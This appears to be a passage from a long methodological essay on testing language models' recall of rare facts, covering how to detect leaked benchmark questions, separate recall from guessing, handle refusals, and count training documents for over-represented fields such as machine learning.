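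### Searching the training corpus

The simplest check is whether a test question shares runs of words with the training corpus. A program searches the corpus for every sequence of *n* consecutive words in the question, so this check requires access to the corpus.

One of Li's tier 5 questions is "In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine founded?" It has 13 words, so if *n* is 13, the search looks for only one sequence, the whole question. If a page in the corpus contains the question, the search finds it.

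Suppose the page instead asks "When was Eliot, a town in York County, Maine, founded?" and gives the answer, 1810. The longest run of words it shares with the original is "in York County, Maine founded", which is five words, so the search misses the page even though a model trained on it would learn the same answer.

Searching for shorter sequences finds more reworded questions but also flags more text that was not copied from the test. For example, a local history might contain the sentence "The town of Eliot in York County, Maine, was founded in 1810." A search for eight-word sequences would flag it because it shares eight consecutive words with the question. A search for 20-word sequences would miss even an exact copy of the question, which has fewer than 20 words.

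The sequence length used to search for overlap can change the result. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a check of whether two small language models scored higher on test questions that overlapped more with the training corpus. The larger model appeared to benefit from overlap on DROP, a reading test, when the search used 13-token sequences, but not when it used 20-token sequences. With so many comparisons, the one positive result could also be chance.

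Researchers find paraphrased test questions by comparing meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers pick the training documents whose lists are closest to a test question's, then ask a language model whether each document covers the same task.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for equivalents of test questions. The search covered a 1% sample of the main corpus and all the data from later training, about 260 gigabytes in total. They found an equivalent training example for every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than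 6.5% of these examples.

Olmo's data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, although its developers had filtered the data for test questions. They have since removed the copies.

Paraphrase search suits programming exercises better than facts. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By that definition, the local history and every other document that gives the date are duplicates of the question about Eliot. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) proposes an even broader definition of contamination that includes any closely related information pointing to the right answer. Under this definition, every correct answer in a test of rare knowledge would be contaminated unless it was a lucky guess.

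### Looking for traces in the model

When the training corpus is secret, researchers have to look for signs of a leak in the model's behaviour. One method is to hide part of a test item, such as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and have the model fill it in. Knowing the subject is little help in guessing the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen the item. This method misses leaked items that a model has learned from but can't repeat word for word.

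Hiding part of a test item also raises false alarms when that part is easy to guess. Li's questions have no wrong options to hide, so a tester would have to hide a word in the question. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hide the longest significant word. In the question about Eliot, that would be "founded", which a model could fill in without having seen the question.

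Another method compares a model's accuracy on the original questions and on reworded ones. A model that has memorised only the wording should do worse on the reworded questions. But rewording can itself make a question harder or easier, so the tester should also reword some questions that the model can't have seen. The method misses a leak if the model has learned the answer well enough to recognise the question in any wording.

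Statistical tests use the probabilities a model assigns to text, which tend to be higher for text it trained on. One of the two such tests that *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) cites looks at the least probable words in a passage, because few words should have very low probabilities if the model has seen the passage.

The other method uses the order of the questions in the benchmark file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to it than to any other order. Suppose a tester compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, and the model assigns the published order the highest probability. Without a leak, this would happen only one time in 100. If the file groups questions by subject or difficulty, the tester has to shuffle within each group, because a grouped list may be more predictable even without a leak.

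The order test misses leaks in which the questions appear separately or in a different order. Both tests need the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Singh also notes that later training can make exposure harder to detect.

### Planting test questions on purpose

Finding a leak doesn't reveal how much it raised the score. To measure that, researchers add test items to training data themselves.

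In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text that contained up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Models that had seen ten copies or fewer scored about the same as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores were nearly perfect. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

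Even one copy made the test text more predictable to almost every model than it would be to an uncontaminated model of any size, according to the group's fitted curve. The curve is an extrapolation, but the result suggests that a statistical test could detect a leak too small to change the score.

The figure of 100 copies can't be used as a danger level for commercial models. The largest model in the experiment trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and 100 copies of MATH come to 140 million tokens, or 2% of that. An accidental leak would never make up 2% of a commercial corpus, which can contain trillions of tokens. However, larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text.

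Singh's experiment is closer to a test of rare facts, because its answers are arbitrary, like birthdays. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, half using databases and half using Python. Each task left one value open and offered four candidates. A private list determined which was right, so a model could not work out the answer from the task itself.

For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to an existing model. Singh trained one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, repeating each answer 64 times. This allowed a comparison of results on the same task with and without exposure to its answer. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing. The table shows how many percentage points exposure added.

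| Model | Tasks | Original wording | Reworded | Data fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

A model that knew between 4% and 14% of the answers and guessed the rest would gain 3.2 to 10.7 points. The size of the gain depends partly on Singh's settings, since the adapters ran at only 28–44% of full strength. The models also learned the answers in a short extra round of training, whereas in a real leak the answers would usually be scattered through a large corpus. The experiment is good evidence that leaked answers raise scores, but it can't be used to predict how much an accidental leak would add.

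Rewording eliminated the gain on MATH in Schaeffer's experiment but hardly affected the gain on Singh's tasks. This is probably because Schaeffer's small models had memorised long solutions word for word, while Singh's had learned to connect a short label with a value, and the label stayed the same in every version. Questions about rare facts are more like Singh's tasks. "Eliot" and "1810" go together however the question is phrased, so a rewording test could easily miss a leak of Li's probes.

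A leak could distort Li's size estimates more than questions about machine learning would. If the leak supplied a tenth of the answers a model would otherwise have missed, a score of 50% would rise to 55%, and the model would look 2.1 times its real size. GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6%, would look 1.3 times its real size. A model that had memorised every answer would appear to have about 58 trillion parameters.

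### The audit of MMLU

Reddy and Karmakar checked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, for leaked questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They conclude that standard benchmark practice can't separate knowledge from familiarity with the questions.

Researchers first searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They flagged the 13.8% of questions whose search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They then hid one wrong option in each question and counted how often models reproduced at least half of the hidden words.

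| Subjects | Questions | Flagged in web search | Hidden option at least half restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 171 | 18.1% | 55.9% |
| Professional | 126 | 12.7% | 44.8% |
| Social sciences | 99 | 12.1% | 39.1% |
| Humanities | 117 | 10.3% | 38.0% |

The differences between subjects in the web search may be due to chance. The gap between science and the humanities is 7.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. Philosophy had the highest rate, 67%, but that is six of nine questions, and the true rate could be from about 35% to 88%.

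A question's presence on the web doesn't prove that a model trained on it. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that leaks add 5.4 points to science scores. They calculated this figure by multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by a fixed factor of 0.4, without measuring the effect directly.

The rewording test used GPT-4o to rewrite 100 other questions from six subjects. One version described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Accuracy on this version fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, 13.5 in computer science, 8.3 in biology, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history.

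In this experiment, the three science subjects lost 9 points on average, less than history and ethics (11) or law (19.8), although Reddy and Karmakar write that science ranks as the most contaminated area in all their experiments. The law and ethics subjects they tested, professional law and moral scenarios, are not among the 15 subjects with the most flagged questions, although they describe both areas as heavily contaminated.

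The size of the overall drop is uncertain too. Average accuracy on the original questions is 61.5% in the results by model but 66.0% in the results by subject, so the drop is either 7.0 or 11.5 points. The study also made no comparison with reworded questions that the models couldn't have seen. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals, which suggests that rewording changed more than how familiar the questions were.

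Reddy and Karmakar report that 72.5% of questions triggered signs of memorisation. A question counted if a model restored half of a hidden wrong option or filled in a hidden word from the question. A fluent reader can guess many missing words from the rest of the sentence, so Reddy and Karmakar use the wrong comparison for the second result: picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, which would almost never succeed.

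DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a technical fault than memorisation. It restored at least half of the hidden option in 76.6% of questions, but it never restored one exactly and never filled in a missing word. In the rewording test, it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that the model had stored the ideas in MMLU without the wording. Their program may instead have graded the long reasoning R1 writes before it answers, which would often contain many of the hidden option's words but would never match it exactly.

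Reddy and Karmakar's conclusion is right about a score on its own, because a correct answer looks the same whether the model learned it from the test or from a textbook. But a suitable comparison can distinguish the two. Singh compared results on the same task with and without exposure, and Artificial Analysis compared results on public and private questions. Reddy and Karmakar recommend that future work use a private set of new questions, matched in difficulty.

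A test of rare facts should reward familiarity with those facts. The only problem is that a model may have gained that familiarity from the test itself.

### Why these checks miss an over-represented field

The machine-learning researcher in the earlier example appeared in 600 documents and the computer architect in 60. Those 600 papers, tutorials and blog posts are legitimate training text. None of them contains the test question, so a search for long word sequences finds no match.

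A paraphrase search could find the 600 documents, but it would also find the architect's 60. Deleting them all as leaks would leave neither fact for a model to learn. The number of documents helps in judging how rare each fact is, but it isn't evidence of a leak.

Tests of the model's behaviour don't help either. A model that has read 600 documents about the researcher may complete the title of their best-known paper, but only because it knows the paper. Rewording the question shouldn't hurt its accuracy, since it has seen the fact in many wordings. It can't recognise the order of questions in the benchmark file, because it has never seen the file. A benchmark could therefore pass every leakage check and still put machine-learning researchers in the wrong difficulty class.

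### Keeping questions private or replacing them

Keeping the questions unpublished only partly protects against leaks, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Sturb and LawrenceC each needed only 8 to 10 hours to check Li's first version and find its flawed questions. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, they credit this speed to Li's release of the data and code.

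The alternative is to keep replacing the questions. Singh cites LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which regularly add recent material. Recent facts would be unfair to older models in a test of stored knowledge, so a designer would do better to write new questions about old facts.

Li writes that the benchmark's software could produce a new set of questions about different people and places in a few hours of computing. Checking the answers would take longer. When Li tried to add more varied facts from Wikidata, between 33% and 46% of the obscure candidates failed a check against other web sources. About 95% of founding years passed, but only 25% of headquarters locations did. The rest often failed because the organisation had moved.

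Neither keeping the questions secret nor replacing them corrects for a field that is over-represented in the training data, because new questions about other machine-learning researchers would be just as easy.

### Li's questions are public

Li's paper contradicts itself about whether the questions are available. The limitations section recommends keeping them private and says that only the method and the testing software are released, but the introduction and conclusion announce the release of the full set.

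Pine AI's public code repository, created on 27 April 2026, contains the full set of questions and the answers that individual models gave. The licence for the questions and results, CC BY 4.0, allows anyone to copy and republish them with credit. Making the repository private now wouldn't remove the copies others have already made.

The repository probably didn't affect Li's published estimates. The newest model in Li's analysis of release dates came out on 12 June 2026, less than seven weeks after the repository appeared, and training data usually end months before a model's release.

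Models trained later are at greater risk because their developers may collect the repository along with other public code. The calibration curve wouldn't correct for this, because it comes from models that were probably trained before the release. A leak would therefore make newer models look larger than older ones. But most of the published model answers to the hardest questions are wrong, and a model that also trained on those files could learn some of the mistakes.

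A developer could also train on the answers deliberately. Pine AI's repository lists one document on how little it would take for a company to manipulate its estimate, and another on a second version of the method that withholds some questions.

Anyone testing a new model on Li's benchmark can check for a leak by writing fresh questions of the same kinds and difficulty, with older models as the control. If the older models do equally well on both sets and the new model does much better on the published one, the new model has probably seen the published questions. The fresh questions would have to stay private until the test was over, and their answers would need more careful checking than those in Li's first set received.

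## How to tell recall of a rare fact from guessing

A model can guess the right answer to a question without having seen the test or learned the fact. Before estimating how often this happens, we need to decide what a correct answer should be evidence of. People often distinguish what a model has "memorised" from what it "genuinely knows". This distinction makes sense in mathematics, where a model can memorise a solution without learning the method, as the small models in Schaeffer's experiment did.

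A model can't work out facts like the founding year of Eliot, Maine, by reasoning. If it answers "1810" without looking it up, it has either memorised the year from some document or made a lucky guess.

### Four routes to a right answer

A model can get a closed-book question right in four ways:

- It recites the answer from a leaked copy of the test.
- It recalls a fact that appeared in thousands of documents, such as the year of the Battle of Hastings.
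- It recalls a fact that appeared in only a few documents, such as Eliot's founding year.
- It infers a likely answer from something else it knows.

Inference can look exactly like recall. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may know where Lindgren was born, or it may guess Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. They collected examples of each kind and found that the middle layers of a model were important for exact recall, while guesses and rules of thumb depended more on the late layers. Detecting the difference this way requires access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

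The purpose of the test determines which of these answers should earn credit. To estimate a model's size, we want to count the rare facts it has stored. The year of the Battle of Hastings is also a stored fact, but it belongs in an easier tier because far more models can recall it. An inferred answer shouldn't count, because a model can use one general pattern about Swedish names to answer questions about millions of people, and that pattern takes little storage.

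The test questions are a sample, so the score should reflect how many similar facts the model knows outside the test. A leaked answer takes up room in the model, but it raises the score without adding any of those facts.

Someone choosing a model to answer questions about small museums might be less strict about inference. If the model usually infers the right answer, it hardly matters that it never stored the facts.

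In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find scientific formulas from data. A model can't demonstrate this if it already knows the published formula, so they checked for recall by describing the variables to each model, showing it no data and asking for the formula five times. They counted the formula as recalled if at least three attempts matched the published version. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all fourteen models and 46 by none. This check can't fully separate recall from inference, because a model might work out a simple formula from the variables alone.

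### Requiring a detail that is hard to guess

Li and Shi try to exclude guesses from NameRank, the recognition score they used to compare tools with their makers. They ask the model about a name and include a short description, such as a professor's university and field. The description never mentions the person's papers, tools or other achievements.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, checks the answer against a profile of the person. It counts the person as recognised only if the answer includes a specific, true fact that the description doesn't imply and that would be hard to guess. A broad field, a nationality or general praise doesn't count. The judge may use its own knowledge to reject a claim, but may accept only claims it can confirm. These rules matter because some models never answer that they don't know and will write a confident biography of anyone.

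Asking an open question also avoids overlooking what a model has learned. A model may be able to name a researcher's best-known system but not where they earned their doctorate, so a question about the doctorate alone would wrongly suggest that the model had learned nothing about the researcher.

Li and Shi asked the same 36 models about 45 people, projects and papers that don't exist, to see how many guesses still get through.

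| Invented subjects | Number | Average recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, software projects, fellowship holders and others | 16 | 1% |
| Computer-science faculty | 10 | 1% |
| Working researchers | 6 | 2% |
| Mathematics and informatics medallists | 9 | 0–1% |
| Papers | 4 | 6% |

Models score higher on papers because a descriptive title helps them guess the topic or where the paper appeared. The 6% is only eight or nine answers out of 144, so one easily guessed title could account for most of them.

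These controls may make guessing about real people look harder than it is. The only facts about an invented researcher are those in their made-up profile, so a guess earns credit only if it matches the profile or the judge makes a mistake. If a model guesses that a real machine-learning professor has published at NeurIPS, the guess is probably true, and the judge has to decide whether it is specific enough. A tougher control would be to mark answers about one real researcher against the profile of another in the same field. Any credit would show how much a model can score with generic details.

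The judge's strictness makes a large difference. Li and Shi had two other models re-mark 538 answers using the same instructions.

| Subjects | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 95% | 93% | 77% |
| Computer-science faculty | 58% | 62% | 28% |
| Working researchers | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| All 538 answers | 57% | 58% | 42% |

Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.1 as the grader keeps the groups in the same order but changes the gaps between them. Recognition falls by 30 points for faculty and 18 for named methods, which widens the gap between the two from 37 points to 49. Li and Shi describe GPT-5.1 as uniformly stricter and conclude that comparisons between groups are unaffected, but that is true only of their order. A statement such as "most models know this professor" therefore depends heavily on which model grades the answers.

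### Subtracting lucky guesses

When a question offers a fixed set of options, a tester can't rule out guessing but can estimate how much it added to the score. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of being right each time. Its accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For example, if a model answers 55 of 100 four-option questions correctly, the chance of guessing right is *c* = 0.25 and the share of answers recalled is *k* = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. The model recalled 40 answers and guessed the other 60, getting 15 of those right by chance.

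Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer gives the same result, because 55 − 45/3 = 40. This correction is known as formula scoring in the testing literature that *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) cites. It is also fair to models that don't guess, since one that knows the same 40 answers and leaves the other 60 questions blank also scores 40.

In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) applied the correction to Qwen2.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They tested it on 1,800 links between drugs and diseases, each time offering the right disease and four random ones. On the roughly 1,600 links where the drug's Wikipedia article didn't name the disease, the model was right 25.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The correction gives 0.051 / 0.80, or about 6%, so the model knew far fewer of these facts than it got right. Sampling error alone puts the true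 figure between about 4% and 9%.

Applying the same formula to their other results shows how much the correction can change a comparison.

| Model | Does Wikipedia's article on the drug name the disease? | Correct answers | Estimated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Yes | 46% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | No | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 66% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 33% | 16% |

On facts missing from the drug's article, the larger model gave only 1.3 times as many correct answers as the smaller one, but after the correction it appears to recall 2.5 times as many of these facts.

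The formula assumes that a model without the answer is equally likely to pick any option, but some wrong options are easier to rule out than others. Rayeed and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5 7B lists of related diseases, typically 14 at a time, and asked it to pick one linked to a particular drug. It succeeded 35.9% of the time, while a rule that ignored the drug and always picked the disease with the most papers in PubMed, a medical database, succeeded 46.8% of the time. This rule is like answering "machine learning" for every computer scientist. Some of the small model's 6% may also come from favouring common diseases.

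The wording of the options in a multiple-choice test can also give away the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 39% accuracy on MMLU when a model saw the options but not the question, compared with 25% for random guessing. If we use 39% as the guessing rate, a score of 55% implies that the model knew 26% of the answers, whereas a guessing rate of 25% would imply 40%. The 39% rate may overcorrect, because a model that spots the only true statement among the options is using some knowledge.

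### How much guessing helps on rare facts

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) suggests deducting points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a guess has probability *c* of being right, the deduction has to be *c* / (1 − *c*) points for guessing to earn nothing on average. With four options, this is a third of a point. If a test asked only for a researcher's field and a third of the researchers worked in machine learning, the deduction would have to be half a point, because always answering "machine learning" would be right a third of the time.

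If a founding year has 500 equally plausible values, deducting 1/499 of a point, or about 0.002, for each wrong answer is enough to cancel the expected gain from guessing. Li's original penalty of one point was about 500 times larger, so on these questions it mainly penalised overconfidence. Dropping it barely changed how much a model could gain by luck. Even a model that could narrow a town's founding year to a single century would guess correctly only 1% of the time.

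Li suspects that lucky or partly informed guesses explain some correct answers in tier 7, where the median model scores about 8%. Blind guesses at years can't explain many of those correct answers. Questions about researchers' fields or about countries leave more room for guessing. The name "Tadekho Hill" may suggest where the hill is, just as Astrid Lindgren's name suggests Sweden.

Asking the same question several times can expose some guesses. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model choosing randomly among five options would get all ten tries right about once in ten million tests. The model that gave Kalai and colleagues three different dates for one birthday would have failed such a test. But the calculation assumes that each guess is independent, and a model that answers "machine learning" for every unfamiliar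 computer scientist will give the same answer all ten times. Repetition therefore helps with dates but not with fields, where guessing is the bigger problem.

### Asking for both sides of a disputed fact

ElephantBench, which Pan and colleagues published in August 2026, makes guessing harder by asking about facts on which sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's birth date. A language model found these disagreements by comparing web pages on similar subjects and marking those that contradicted one another. Pan and colleagues sampled 4,127 contradictions and had another model write two questions about each, one naming the subject and one describing it through clues. They kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported both accounts and human reviewers approved it. After they removed duplicates, 1,094 of the 8,254 questions remained.

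An answer is complete if it gives every documented account and nothing false, partial if it gives only some of the accounts, and a failure if it gives none or includes a wrong one. A model therefore can't succeed by listing many dates, and a blind guess would have to get two particular dates right. Kimi K3 had the top score, 52%, and gave partial answers to another 45% of the questions. On 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave a complete answer.

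A model that gives a partial answer may still have stored the missing account. For example, it may have seen 27 August given as Mother Teresa's birth date but treated it as an error. Pan and colleagues describe two cases in which a model gave both accounts when it answered directly, but left one out after reasoning because it treated the other as the consensus. The strict score therefore depends on both what a model has stored and what it selects for its answer.

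They also counted how many documents in their web corpus supported each account, and estimated how recall changed with each count while holding the other fixed. The table shows the change in percentage points when a count rises by one standard deviation. Pan and colleagues report four of the six figures, and the other two follow because the three shares must add up to 100%.

| More documents for | Complete answers | Partial answers | Failures |
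|---|---|---|---|
| The more common account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The less common account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

When more text supports the common account, models fail less often, but they don't give complete answers more often. Complete answers also require documents that support the less common account, just as recalling the year a bridge opened requires documents that give the year, however often others mention the bridge. This pattern is only a correlation, but it suggests that the models were mostly recalling, because blind guesses wouldn't vary with the number of documents supporting each account.

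On average, models gave complete answers to 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, but only 6.2% of those about consumer products and services. Pan and colleagues suggest that developers often include Wikipedia several times in their training data, which would help models answer the first group of questions. If so, even facts taken from discarded web pages can be about subjects that are over-represented in the training data.

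### When a model knows the answer but doesn't give it

A model can also score too low. Li's benchmark and NameRank both give no credit for "I don't know", although a cautious model may answer this way when it has stored the fact but has low confidence in it.

Li's clearest example compares two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The older model declined to answer 15% of tier 5 questions, and the newer one declined 85%. On Li's curve, the two scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters, so the newer model looks more than 20 times smaller.

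Li thinks refusals explain most of the difference, provided that Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as the older model. The older model's correct answers make that plausible but don't prove it, because the two models may have stored different facts. The extra refusals in tier 5 explain at most 10 points of the 21.5-point gap, even if every one replaced a correct answer, because each tier contributes a seventh of the score.

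Comparing a model's scores with and without reasoning gives better evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 11 points lower when it reasons before answering, and Li attributes such drops largely to extra refusals. Reasoning doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't have erased any facts. Some of the lost points may have been lucky guesses, but probably not many, since most of the questions are hard to guess.

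Rayeed and colleagues found that telling a model to be cautious can reduce correct answers even when the text it is given contains the answer. They gave three models passages about drugs and told the models to decline if a passage named only a broad category of disease. This instruction reduced correct answers by 6.3 percentage points on questions where the passage named the exact disease.

A model may also try to answer but fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95–98% of the facts it tested. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly, but only 11–12% when they reasoned first. A wrong answer, like a refusal, is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

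One remedy for refusals is to tell the model to give its best guess every time and then apply the correction for guessing. This would suit founding years, where luck adds little, but a model that refuses very often might ignore the instruction. Another is to measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, without asking for an answer. Pan and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.6 27B and found that it gave more complete answers and fewer wrong ones when it assigned higher probability to the documented answers. Like the statistical tests for leaks, this method works only when the company provides the model's probabilities.

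Asking a model whom it knows is less reliable. Li and Shi showed three leading models pairs of names and asked which person or thing they knew more about. The models almost never claimed to know someone who didn't exist, and chose an invented name over one they knew in only one of 684 comparisons. But they understated their knowledge. When a model's earlier answers showed that it knew only one of two real names, it still declined to choose between them in 14–23% of cases.

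## Alternatives to dropping a whole field

Asking for a hard-to-guess detail removes most of the gain from guessing, but it doesn't make over-represented facts rarer. Li deals with those facts by excluding machine learning. Most alternatives keep the over-represented field's questions in the test.

### What exclusion costs

A benchmark that excludes machine learning gives little indication of how well a model knows the field. This matters to someone who wants a model to answer questions about AI research, but hardly matters for estimating a model's size, because any large sample of rare facts will do. The filter also discards good questions, such as those about some machine-learning researchers who appear in only a handful of documents. These questions test rare knowledge as well as questions about equally obscure computer architects.

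Any such filter has to define where the field ends. Li's filter excludes someone who works on neural networks in general but keeps someone who trains them on photographs, because it counts computer vision as a separate field. Labels also go out of date, because Li takes them from a person's five most-cited papers, which tend to be old. A researcher who spent 20 years on operating systems and now builds language models may keep the old label for years. The reason for the filter could also disappear if people start writing just as much about another field.

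The filter does not exclude other over-represented subjects. For questions about institutions and places, Li compared how often models gave the right year with the rate predicted from the number of Wikipedia editions.

| Year asked for | Questions | Difference from prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of a journal | 40 | +20 points |
| Founding of a university | 60 | +12 points |
| Founding of a museum | 37 | −10 points |
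| Founding of a sports club | 37 | −14 points |
| Opening of a bridge | 20 | −22 points |
| Founding of a town or other place | 44 | −31 points |

Li kept all these kinds of question and used the landmark models to sort them by difficulty. Machine learning questions could have been handled the same way.

Computer science as a whole may also be over-represented, since programmers write a great deal online. Li's data can't show whether computer scientists are unusually familiar to language models, because all 345 researchers in the set are computer scientists. Adding researchers from other subjects with equal citation counts wouldn't settle the question, since 300 citations may be a lot in one subject and few in another. A fair comparison needs a count of the documents themselves.

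### Counting documents in an open corpus

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search tool that can count any phrase in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The tool first builds a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. Occurrences of "Janick Edinger" are then next to one another in the list, so the tool can count them by finding the first and the last. On one large corpus, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

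Building the list is the demanding part, because the list and the text together take up about 7 bytes per token. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the Olmo 3 models. This took 16 large computers seven days and produced an index of about 50 terabytes. Once an index exists, each count takes almost no computation.

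The tool can also combine phrases. A designer could search for documents that contain either "Janick Edinger" or "J. Edinger" and also the title of one of Edinger's papers. To build a test this way, the designer would:

1. draw a large pool of researchers from every field, including machine learning
2. count the documents that pair each name with the fact in question
3. sort the researchers into bands, such as 1–10, 11–100 and 101–1,000 documents
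4. draw the same number of questions from each band.

The machine-learning researcher with 600 documents and the architect with 60 would fall into different bands, so the benchmark would not need to exclude either.

*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) used a similar procedure for pairs of related names, such as a person and the place where they studied. It counted how often the two names appeared in the same sentence and drew 500 examples from each of three frequency bands. Some types of fact, including where people studied or lived, had too few examples in the highest band, so the researchers filled the gaps with other types. The mix of facts therefore differed between bands, which makes it harder to tell whether frequency or subject matter explains a difference in scores. A designer who wants the same mix in every band needs a much larger pool.

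Counts of exact phrases contain errors. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. A search for the full name misses documents that call them "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds documents about the city. The researchers instead used software that links each mention, even a pronoun, to a particular person or thing. More than 97% of the passages it retrieved were about the right subject. For phrase searches, that share fell to as low as 27% when they retrieved more passages.

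Linking every mention in 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia took eight graphics processors five days, and at that speed the Olmo corpus would take them about 28 years. A designer could use phrase search to find likely documents and run the linking software only on those. If the name is a researcher's, searching for it together with a paper title should exclude most namesakes even without linking.

Zero counts are a harder problem. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) left out every name with a count of zero, because a zero can mean that the software failed to recognise the name. A test of rare facts can't leave out zeros so easily, since the rarest facts are the most likely to have them, and someone would have to check those facts by hand.

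Even an imperfect count may be better than a rarity proxy. Wikipedia page views are one of the better proxies. They had a correlation of 0.77 with recognition on the 78 questions for which Li had them, compared with 0.50 for the number of language editions across all 557 Wikidata questions. But page views may not work for the rarest subjects. For each of five kinds of names, such as people and products, Mozafari and colleagues drew 5,000 names and kept the 200 with the highest counts and the 200 with the lowest. The rank correlation between page views and counts averaged 0.76 across all the names they kept but 0.10 among the rare ones, and it was zero for rare people.

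The way they chose the names exaggerates this contrast. Leaving out the middle 4,600 raises the overall correlation, because almost any measure can separate very famous names from very obscure ones. The 200 rarest names may differ so little in their counts that small errors scramble their order. The low correlation among them is still a concern, because Li's hardest questions are about obscure people.

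### Matching researchers on mentions

With document counts, one could also test the reason for Li's filter. One would pair each machine-learning researcher with a researcher in another field whose name and work appear together in about the same number of documents, then ask many models about both. If *k*, the number of documents per citation, is 2 in machine learning and 0.2 in computer architecture, as in the earlier example, a machine-learning researcher with 300 citations would be paired with one in computer architecture with 3,000.

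A designer could pair each machine-learning researcher with a researcher from another field who appears in about as many documents. If models recognised both equally often on average, extra documents would be enough to explain any machine-learning advantage, and the designer could include the field by sorting questions by document count. If models still recognised the machine-learning researchers more often, there would have to be another cause, such as the field being easy to guess.

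The pairs should also have similarly distinctive names, since models recognise people with common names less often. If recognition rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, as assumed earlier, 100 pairs would give a margin of error of about 8 points on the average difference, which is precise enough to detect a large advantage. The main difficulty would be finding partners at the extremes, because few architects may appear in as many documents as the best-known machine-learning researchers.

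### Reporting scores with and without the field

A simpler option is to keep the machine-learning questions and publish two scores, one that includes them and one that doesn't. Readers could then see how much the field changes each model's score. Each version would need its own calibration curve, because the extra questions also change the scores of the models of known size.

Li has already made this kind of comparison for the 89 ambiguous questions. Without them, model size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy, up from 90%, and the prediction interval narrowed from a factor of 3.45 to 3.20. Li could apply the same test to machine learning. If adding the field made the curve fit noticeably worse, that would be evidence for excluding it.

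Even a good fit would leave some doubt, because the curve comes only from open models and can't show whether companies trained their closed models on far more machine-learning text.

### Fixed shares and weights

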